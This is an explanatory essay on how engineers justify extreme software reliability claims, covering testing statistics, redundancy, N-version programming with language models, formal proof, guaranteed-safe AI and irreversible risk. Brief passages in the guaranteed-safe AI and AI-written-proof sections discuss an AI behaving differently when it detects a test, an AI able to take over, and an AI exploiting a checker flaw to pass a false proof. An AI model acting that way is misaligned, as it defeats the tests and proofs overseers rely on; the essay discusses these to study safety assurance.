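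Suppose engineers put a system through *n* trials and it never fails. If its true chance of failing on each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate they can't reasonably rule out, they ask when a clean record would be a one-in-20 fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

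*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. To claim less than one failure in a billion hours with the same confidence, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

To claim that a system fails no more than once in n uses, engineers need about 3n tests without a failure for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6n for 99 per cent. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) applies the 99 per cent rule to the software that protects a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers need about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure to claim that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 emergencies, and 46,000 to claim once in 10,000. They ran a test of the larger size on the protection software at Sizewell B, a reactor in England. Such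 tests are practical because real emergencies are rare and brief, so engineers can simulate thousands of them.

The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, the testers recognise every failure, and the system stays the same. Programmers who correct a fault after a failure may introduce a worse one, so Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting again from zero.

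### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined the ways of showing that software is reliable enough for a flight control system. Software doesn't wear out, and a program's answer to a given input is either right or wrong. But nobody can predict when an aircraft will meet an input the program gets wrong, so failures still occur at random and engineers can describe them by a rate.

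The simplest method is to run copies of the system until some fail. If *n* copies run until *r* failures have occurred, the expected duration is the average time between failures multiplied by *r*/*n*. Butler and Finelli use the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the limit for airliners. With ten copies running, the first failure would take about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. One failure would also be too little evidence to estimate the true rate well, so a proper test would have to last longer.

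Developers might hope to save time with a *reliability growth model*, in which they record how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent over six stages of debugging, and each bug removed cut the rate to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

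To meet the target, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second could fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach that rate by removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even if a system received one input a minute and could be tested 1,000 times faster than that, it would take between 19 and 66 years.

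Real projects show the same diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood describes a command and control system for which total testing time had reached 22 times the average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. He also cites IBM data on several large products, in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use. A program with 5,000 such faults would still fail about once a year.

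### Predicting the future from a clean record

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on working. Suppose that before any testing an engineer considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, high rates look much less plausible than low ones, and the chance of surviving another *t* hours works out as

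*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If it has run for a year, it is as likely as not to last another year, but the engineer can be 99 per cent confident only that it will last another three or four days. After ten years without failure, its chance of lasting a further billion hours is about one in 11,000.

An engineer who has other evidence can start from a more favourable assumption. The usual evidence is that the developers followed good practice, but Littlewood points out that little data links particular practices to the reliability of the finished software. Even good data would describe the average project, and an individual program could be much worse. At Sizewell B, the experts considered the development process, the testing and an automated analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a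 claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, although the original requirement was one in 10,000. A review of the whole plant found that the lower reliability was good enough.

### Two channels with a common cause

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed building a reliable computer from unreliable parts by feeding the same data to several machines and accepting the majority's answer. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that redundancy became central to engineering partly because it also let engineers calculate levels of reliability too high to demonstrate in laboratory tests.

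Consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can do the job. Engineers have tested each one about 3,000 times and claim that it fails once in 1,000 demands. If the channels fail independently, both will fail together once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

demands. To show this directly, the engineers would have needed 3 million tests without a failure.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both. The chance of losing both channels on a given demand is

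0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009,

or about 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times worse. A third channel would almost eliminate the second term but leave the first as it was, so the engineers would do better to separate the two channels they have. They would need to cut the common share from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent just to reach two failures in a million. They would also have trouble telling which share they had, because they could learn it only by observing double failures.

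Butler and Finelli accept that two computers in different boxes, with different power supplies and good shielding, will suffer most physical faults independently. But even well-separated hardware shares its surroundings. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. Downer reports that airlines had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

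A duplicate doesn't protect against a mistake in the design, because it has the same mistake. The Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight, in 1996, after its guidance computer was given a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was running the same program and shut down within milliseconds of the first.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

To guard against design mistakes, engineers can use *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each give a wrong answer once in a million inputs. If the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion inputs. At one input a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. If the errors aren't independent,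 the chance of a failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

To narrow that range, the engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together. A double failure is a failure of the whole system, so it must be as rare as the system's target requires, and showing this would take as long as testing the system directly. A long test with no double failures can even mislead them. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true figure is once in 10 million. The engineers could test for 100 years and would probably see no double failure.

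In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using programs that failed often enough to measure. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence system, without consulting one another. The program had to examine a set of radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the main trial of a million. The programs failed on an average of about 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

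Engineers have debated how far to trust this experiment, because the programmers were students, the acceptance test was short, and professional teams working to stricter rules might have removed some of the shared mistakes. Butler and Finelli add that an experiment of this kind can never settle the matter for very reliable software, because double failures would be too rare to observe. But they report that other researchers' experiments led to the same conclusion as this one, and there is a general reason to expect that result.

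In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written quite separately will tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a version of their formula. If *a* and *b* are the chances that two programs fail on a particular input, then over all inputs

P(both fail) = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for one programmer also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Both fail together on

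0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of inputs, or one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. More careful programmers would fail less often, but they would still tend to fail in the same places. The formula also suggests a remedy. If two methods find different inputs hard, the covariance can be negative, and the pair will do better than independence predicts.

Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* reports that voting still helped in 1986, when groups of three programs were considerably more reliable on average than single ones. Aircraft flight controls and railway signals that use diverse versions have also done well in long service. But nobody can say beforehand how much a particular set of versions will improve reliability.

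### The experiment repeated with language models

N-version programming stayed rare partly because separate programming teams are expensive. Language models can now write many versions cheaply, so researchers have asked whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200-case test, and 27 of those made no errors in a million further cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they checked the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle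 is much larger than the smallest one that covers the points.

The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average from 387 failures per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures per million cases, and none had more than 419, so voting seems to have removed nearly all the errors that programs made on their own and left the ones they shared.

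Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed a few basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. For example, two programs that each fail two tests out of ten should share

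2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4

failures on average if they fail independently. They would fail exactly the same two tests only once in 45 times.

On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than they would have if failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, about 72 per cent did. A single program solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the improvement expected from independent failures, and the share fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The best pair of models solved 97 per cent of problems, but the better of the two solved 98 per cent alone.

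Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

The study did not include the largest models, and it left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Its measure of independence also treats the tests in each group as equally hard, so some of the overlap may come from difficult tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, rather than from similar reasoning. Shared failures make a vote fail whatever their cause. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems should favour independence because their specifications are clear, whereas programmers on real projects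 can misread ambiguities in the same way. This is plausible, but a larger project also leaves more room for different designs.

### What engineers can claim instead

Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept lower reliability targets or stop expecting experiments to confirm the extreme ones. Statisticians have since looked for ways to justify somewhat stronger claims than testing alone can support, without assuming failures are independent.

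One approach is *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the beliefs they are prepared to defend, then assume the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous fault at all, and it then passes *n* trials. The worst place for the remaining 10 per cent of their belief is on a failure rate of about 1/*n*. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the trials, and a much lower one would do little harm. The chance of failure on the next trial is then at most about

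(0.1 × e⁻¹ × 1/*n*) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻¹) ≈ 0.04/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, this limit is 4 in 100,000. Someone who started by treating all failure rates as equally plausible would get about 1 in 1,000. The belief in perfection also improves on Littlewood and Strigini's even odds, because a system with a 90 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however long it runs. But the assessors must justify the 90 per cent on grounds other than the trials, and if they can defend only 50 per cent, the limit rises to about 0.28/*n*.

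Few people would claim 90 per cent for a large program. Sizewell B's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, but a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up, and Littlewood suggests that engineers might credibly claim that something so simple is perfect. If the backup is perfect, the two can never fail together. If it isn't, he assumes that it fails every time the main system does. This gives

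P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in a million demands. Nobody could test for that figure directly, but both inputs are modest enough to support with evidence. Multiplying them is also easier to justify than multiplying the failure rates of two unreliable channels, which tend to fail on the same hard demands. The backup's design is either perfect or imperfect, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next.

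The estimates themselves may still share an error. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the engineers misunderstood the plant, and that this would make both numbers ten times worse. The average risk is then

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00001,

about ten times the original figure.

Burns and Littlewood think engineers can largely avoid this problem when the danger is that a computer will respond too late. They would measure how long the main channel takes to respond, and use the code and processor of a simpler channel to calculate the longest it could take. An error in the measurements need not affect the calculation. But both methods assume the engineers chose the right deadline. If the deadline is too late to keep an aircraft stable, the aircraft will be lost even if both channels always meet it.

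## Can mathematical proof remove the remaining errors?

Testing alone can't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. In the calculation for Sizewell B, Littlewood avoided this problem by supposing that a simple backup system might be perfect. A mathematical proof is the most direct evidence of perfection that engineers can offer.

In *formal verification*, engineers write a *specification*, a precise logical statement of what a system must do, and a *model*, a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. They then prove that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows. A program called a *proof checker* confirms each step.

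### A pump that meets its specification

Suppose a hospital pump gives a painkiller when the patient presses a button. The specification requires that it never give more than 10 milligrams in any hour by the clock, such as from 1:00 to 2:00. The program keeps a running total and follows two rules:

- When the patient asks for a dose, give it only if the total would stay at or below 10, and add it to the total.
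- When the clock reaches a new hour, set the total back to zero.

The total starts at zero, and neither rule can take it above the limit. The pump therefore meets its specification however often the patient presses the button. This argument covers every possible sequence of steps, while a tester could try only some of them. A property that every step preserves, such as the total staying within the limit, is called an *invariant*.

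The patient can still receive 10 milligrams at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:00, and that much in a minute could stop their breathing. The engineers meant to limit the dose in any 60 minutes, but their specification limits it only within each clock hour. Even if they correct the specification and prove that the program meets it, the pump may still be dangerous. Changing the battery erases the total dose recorded so far, and because the model includes no battery, the proof is valid only for a pump that never loses power.

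### A proved kernel and a proved compiler

An operating system's *kernel* has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first general-purpose kernel with a complete proof that its code does what its specification requires. They wrote an abstract description of every operation, a more detailed version and the C code, and proved that each layer behaves only as the layer above allows. About 80 per cent of the properties they proved concerned invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation must preserve.

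The kernel is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (the processor's own instructions). The first proof took 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of the C code, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The team also simplified the problem by running the kernel on a single processor with interruptions mostly switched off. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian institute that employed many of the team, list about 460 bugs, 160 of them in the C code.

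Klein and colleagues wrote that "verification can never be absolute". They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, handling of the processor's caches and hardware were all correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors an automatic tool now checks the finished machine code against the proof, so users needn't trust the compiler. The developers review the assembly code, start-up code and handling of memory by hand, so faults could remain there. The proof also depends on the hardware working properly. A particle that flipped a bit in memory, as Airbus suspected in the JetBlue A320, could make a proved program misbehave.

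A compiler translates the code that programmers write into machine instructions, and a faulty one can put errors into a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled random programs with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs for a program differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

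One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers found errors in its early versions, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a blog post, quotes their finding that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler's middle stages, which rearrange the program to run faster. By early 2011 they could no longer make CompCert produce wrong code. This is good evidence for the value of proof, because the testers were independent and their method had found errors in all the other compilers.

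### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them fails. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three that researchers had proved correct. They found 16:

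| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | Interrupting a tool could make it pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing in it ruled out carrying out the same request twice |

The proof for one of the systems, Chapar, holds only if the network is reliable, but Chapar's programmers sent messages through a service that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could replace a new value with an old one.

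The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent. They found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unproved systems. The 16 bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts met, so the researchers built a testing tool for those parts, which can detect 13 of the 16. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the study suggests that proof and testing work well together, because testers can skip the proved code and focus on its assumptions.

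### How often are proofs wrong?

Mathematicians make mistakes too, and hardly anyone has measured how many. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on the evidence, finds little beyond anecdotes. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were "plain wrong". Another mathematician guessed that about 1 per cent of papers were that badly flawed. Even at the lower rate, a proof can't by itself justify a claim that the risk of an accident is one in a billion.

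According to the essay, a faulty proof usually has a true conclusion. When publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them. She could repair every theorem except one, in a paper Hilbert had written in old age.

This is less reassuring for software. Mathematicians tend to try to prove claims they have good reason to believe, and an error in one step may leave the main idea intact. A program depends on thousands of details, any of which may be wrong. The seL4 programmers were experts, yet their C code did not meet its specification until they had corrected those 160 bugs.

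Machine checking removes most of the ordinary mistakes in a proof. If people made one mistake in every 1,000 lines, a proof as long as seL4's would contain 200, and a reader would probably miss some. A checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The checker could be faulty, but Klein and colleagues could export their proof in a form that a second, much simpler checker can examine independently. The tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the software around the checker's logical core. These cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors in the logic now seem much less worrying than a proof of the wrong statement.

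### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to the effects that an AI system has on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful systems, partly because a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They propose three components:

- A *world model* predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action.
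- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it won't.

The AI can be too complicated to understand, as long as people can check the proof. The proposal can be more or less ambitious. A world model might be a set of cause-and-effect relationships that experts have reviewed, or something that engineers have derived from the laws of physics. A specification might cover one narrow property, such as a drone staying inside a boundary, or it might cover everything people could want.

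The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that it is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, then a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With an *ε* of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent after 10,000. To guarantee 99.9 per cent over 10,000 steps, engineers would need an *ε* of about 1 in 10 million. If they justified that number by trials, the 3/*n* rule would require about 30 million steps without a discrepancy, under conditions like those the AI will meet, so the proof would still depend on the kind of testing it was supposed to avoid.

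Their second reply is that an AI able to take over the world would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model can be accurate without people being able to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to check a model of human behaviour, since an accurate one would itself be a very capable AI. They suggest the model could instead list everything a person might do, and the verifier would have to show the AI is safe in every case. This is sound but can be very restrictive. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be provably safe only if it passes very slowly. If the engineers leave that possibility out, the guarantee no longer covers a common kind of accident.

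They also point out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is their best reply, because other engineers can challenge an assumption once somebody has written it down. An explicit model helps less with assumptions that nobody thinks to question. If Boeing had written a world model of the early 737 fuselage, it would probably have assumed that the glue was sound and the tear straps were reliable.

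Harm is also difficult to define. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not hit anything, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. A specification could forbid the chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using measurable substitutes for harm, or several specifications at once so that one may catch what another misses. These ideas are promising for an AI with a narrow job, such as balancing an electricity grid, but much less so for all of an AI's behavior.

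### ARIA narrows its aims

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put the idea into practice with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan, published in 2024, was to run AI in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that could verify its behaviour. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

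Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, that it changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that help any AI write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round will run to completion. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight newly funded cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

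Software suits proof better than power grids do, because engineers can describe exactly what a program receives and sends. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for those projects, argues that defenders could use proof to eliminate whole classes of attack. In an earlier American military programme, proved components, including seL4, withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. But ARIA's argument excludes attackers who trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. ARIA cites estimates that the attacks its argument covers account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime.

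ARIA also plans to test the proved systems by attacking them. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and proving a component, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it. ARIA's stated reasons are that the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may leave out real attacks, and the assumptions may fail in use.

### Proofs written by AI

Proof has not been used more widely mainly because it takes so much labour. ARIA estimates that seL4 took about 27 person-years and CompCert six. AI can now do some of this work. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, models had to write both a program and its proof from a specification alone. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, where the author must supply more of the proof.

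Other results also vary. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* shows a gap of at least 75 percentage points between how often code from leading models up to April 2026 passed tests and how often the models could prove it correct. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, describes an AI agent that completed many hard proof steps but still needed an expert to guide it. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports a more automated system that produced over 1,200 checked theorems about three existing programs, with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

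People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI, because the checker applies the same test whoever wrote it. This argument has two weaknesses. A person writing a proof is unlikely to find a fault in the checker by accident, but an AI that tries millions of variations might find one and produce a false proof that passes. The AI may also choose what to prove, and *VeriBench* (2026), another benchmark, found that stating the right theorem was at least as serious an obstacle as proving it.

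Ten AI agents wrote a file compressor called lean-zip and proved, among other things, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker could send a file made some other way.

In April 2026 a programmer used another AI agent to attack lean-zip with malformed files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports more than 105 million attempts over about 19 hours. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it crashed the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved correct. It also found a more serious fault in the *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

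To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime set aside 24 + *n* bytes of memory. The computer's numbers go up only to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero. A malformed file of 156 bytes could claim to hold 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and the sum then became

24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1 − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The program would set aside 23 bytes and might then write far more data than that into memory. Every proof about a running Lean program had assumed that this code worked.

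Companies already use proved code commercially. According to a talk from the developers of Lean (2026), an Amazon service that protects people's privacy in shared data relies on components with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon extracts the finished code with its own tool, so it must trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, we will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. Even if an AI can produce 1,200 theorems with little help, someone must still decide whether those are the right theorems to prove.

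### Which accidents would proof have prevented?

Attempting a proof would probably have revealed the Therac-25 fault that injured patients in Tyler. Anyone trying to prove that the beam always matched the screen would have had to consider an operator who made a correction within eight seconds, and the proof would have failed.

It is less clear whether a proof would have saved Ariane 5. Its guidance program came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the number that caused the failure small enough for the program to handle. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's flight path would have been correct, but it would have saved Ariane 5 only if somebody had noticed that the assumption no longer held.

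The 737 MAX's MCAS software did what its designers intended, and their mistakes were in the requirements rather than the code. A proof that the code met the requirements would have missed those mistakes, and it might have made matters worse by adding to Boeing's confidence.

Proof can therefore strengthen the case for Littlewood's simple backup, but it doesn't remove errors in the requirement. Suppose engineers put the chance that the backup is imperfect at 1 in 100, split equally between errors in the code and errors in the requirement. A sound proof would remove nearly all of the first half, leaving about 1 in 200. The earlier limit on joint failures would then fall from one in a million demands to one in 2 million. To lower it further, the engineers would have to check the requirement against the plant.

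## What changes when a single failure cannot be undone?

People often learn from a failure that a requirement is wrong, as Parliament did with train brakes after Armagh. An *irretrievable failure*, one that allows no repair or second attempt, would end this kind of learning.

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, but an irretrievable failure leaves nobody able to use the lesson. People must therefore judge the *residual error*, the faults that remain after all design, testing and review, without ever having seen the failure they want to prevent.

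The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to humanity in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Wars, epidemics and accidents such as Chernobyl have killed many people, but the survivors could change their habits and institutions. People couldn't manage an existential risk this way, so they would have to foresee it and pay to prevent it. Bostrom also thought they might struggle to take such a disaster seriously because nobody has witnessed one.

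People can still learn from smaller failures. The engineers at EBR-II worked up to full power in steps, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 exposed faults in the warning system without starting a war. But small failures help only if they come before the large one and resemble it.

Some dangers might give no warning. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires. A thin coating of oxide keeps the grains from reacting, so the inhabitants have rarely seen a fire. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across all the sand. Anyone who knew the chemistry could easily have started it, but the idea would have seemed absurd to everyone else. Nielsen thinks it is an open question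 whether Earth has a similar weakness, and the example shows why a long history without a disaster may not settle it.

### The argument began with reactors

Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which analysts sometimes put at about one in 10 million per reactor each year. Checking this directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Analysts who calculated the figure instead had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail.

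The West German physicist Wolf Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, explained why some risk always remains. Engineers understand the laws that govern a control rod very well, but they can't know the exact condition of every rod, valve and weld at every moment. They can always learn more, and so reduce the residual risk below any level they choose, but they can't eliminate it.

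Engineers traditionally deal with this ignorance by trial and error, which Häfele considered unacceptable for reactor safety. They can test the parts separately, but then they must assume how the parts will affect one another. Testing the whole plant removes that assumption, but it shows only that one plant worked on one occasion. Häfele used "hypotheticality" for the risks that no experiment can test, and he expected arguments about them to remain inconclusive. The idea was also useful in public debate, where, according to Goumri (2022), promoters of nuclear energy had begun to call accidents "hypothetical" rather than impossible.

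Reactors did later melt, and the industry learned from it. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* describes how experience gradually tests an estimate. After Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another core melting, which counts mildly against a rate as high as one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years. People may reasonably find a reactor accident intolerable, but it isn't strictly irretrievable, because Chernobyl and Fukushima left other reactors and engineers who could change them. The three-step argument applies fully only to failures that would leave no one able to make such changes.

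### How small risks accumulate

A risk that looks small in one year can be large over a century. If the chance of an irretrievable failure is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of having one within 100 years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 per cent. Over 1,000 years it is about 63 per cent. To keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent, the yearly risk *p* has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99,

which gives a *p* of about 1 in 10,000.

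When a failure cannot be undone, everybody who runs the same kind of risk has to share one limit on the total. Weinberg's *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* uses an estimate that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years. The owner of one reactor might well accept that risk, but a world with 10,000 reactors, which some forecasters then expected, would have a meltdown every two years. If meltdowns could not be undone and the world wanted to keep its total risk to 1 per cent a century, each reactor's risk would have to be below one in 100 million a year.

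A constant risk, however small, eventually becomes a near certainty. A civilisation can have a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling, and it has to fall fast enough. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, roughly what 0.1 per cent a year comes to:

| Risk in later centuries | Chance of surviving 20 centuries | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
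| Stays at 10 per cent | 12 per cent | Practically none |
| 10 per cent divided by the number of the century (5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on) | 69 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Halves every century (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) | 81 per cent | 81 per cent |

When the risk halves every century, the yearly danger eventually becomes negligible, and the risks of all the centuries add up to only 20 per cent. When the risk falls more slowly, as in the middle row, each century is safer than the last, but the total still grows without limit, so the chance of survival approaches zero. A new technology can interrupt the decline in risk by adding a danger that nobody has begun to reduce.

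### When the safety argument may be wrong

Nobody can measure the rate of a failure that can happen only once, so somebody has to calculate it. Hansson's case for putting lifeboats on an unsinkable ship was that the calculation itself might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the same worry as a formula:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

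Here *X* means the catastrophe happens and *A* means the safety argument is sound. A safety report normally gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(*X*), the chance of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader allows only one chance in 1,000 that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, the reader thinks a catastrophe unlikely and gives that one chance in 1,000 too. The total is

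0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

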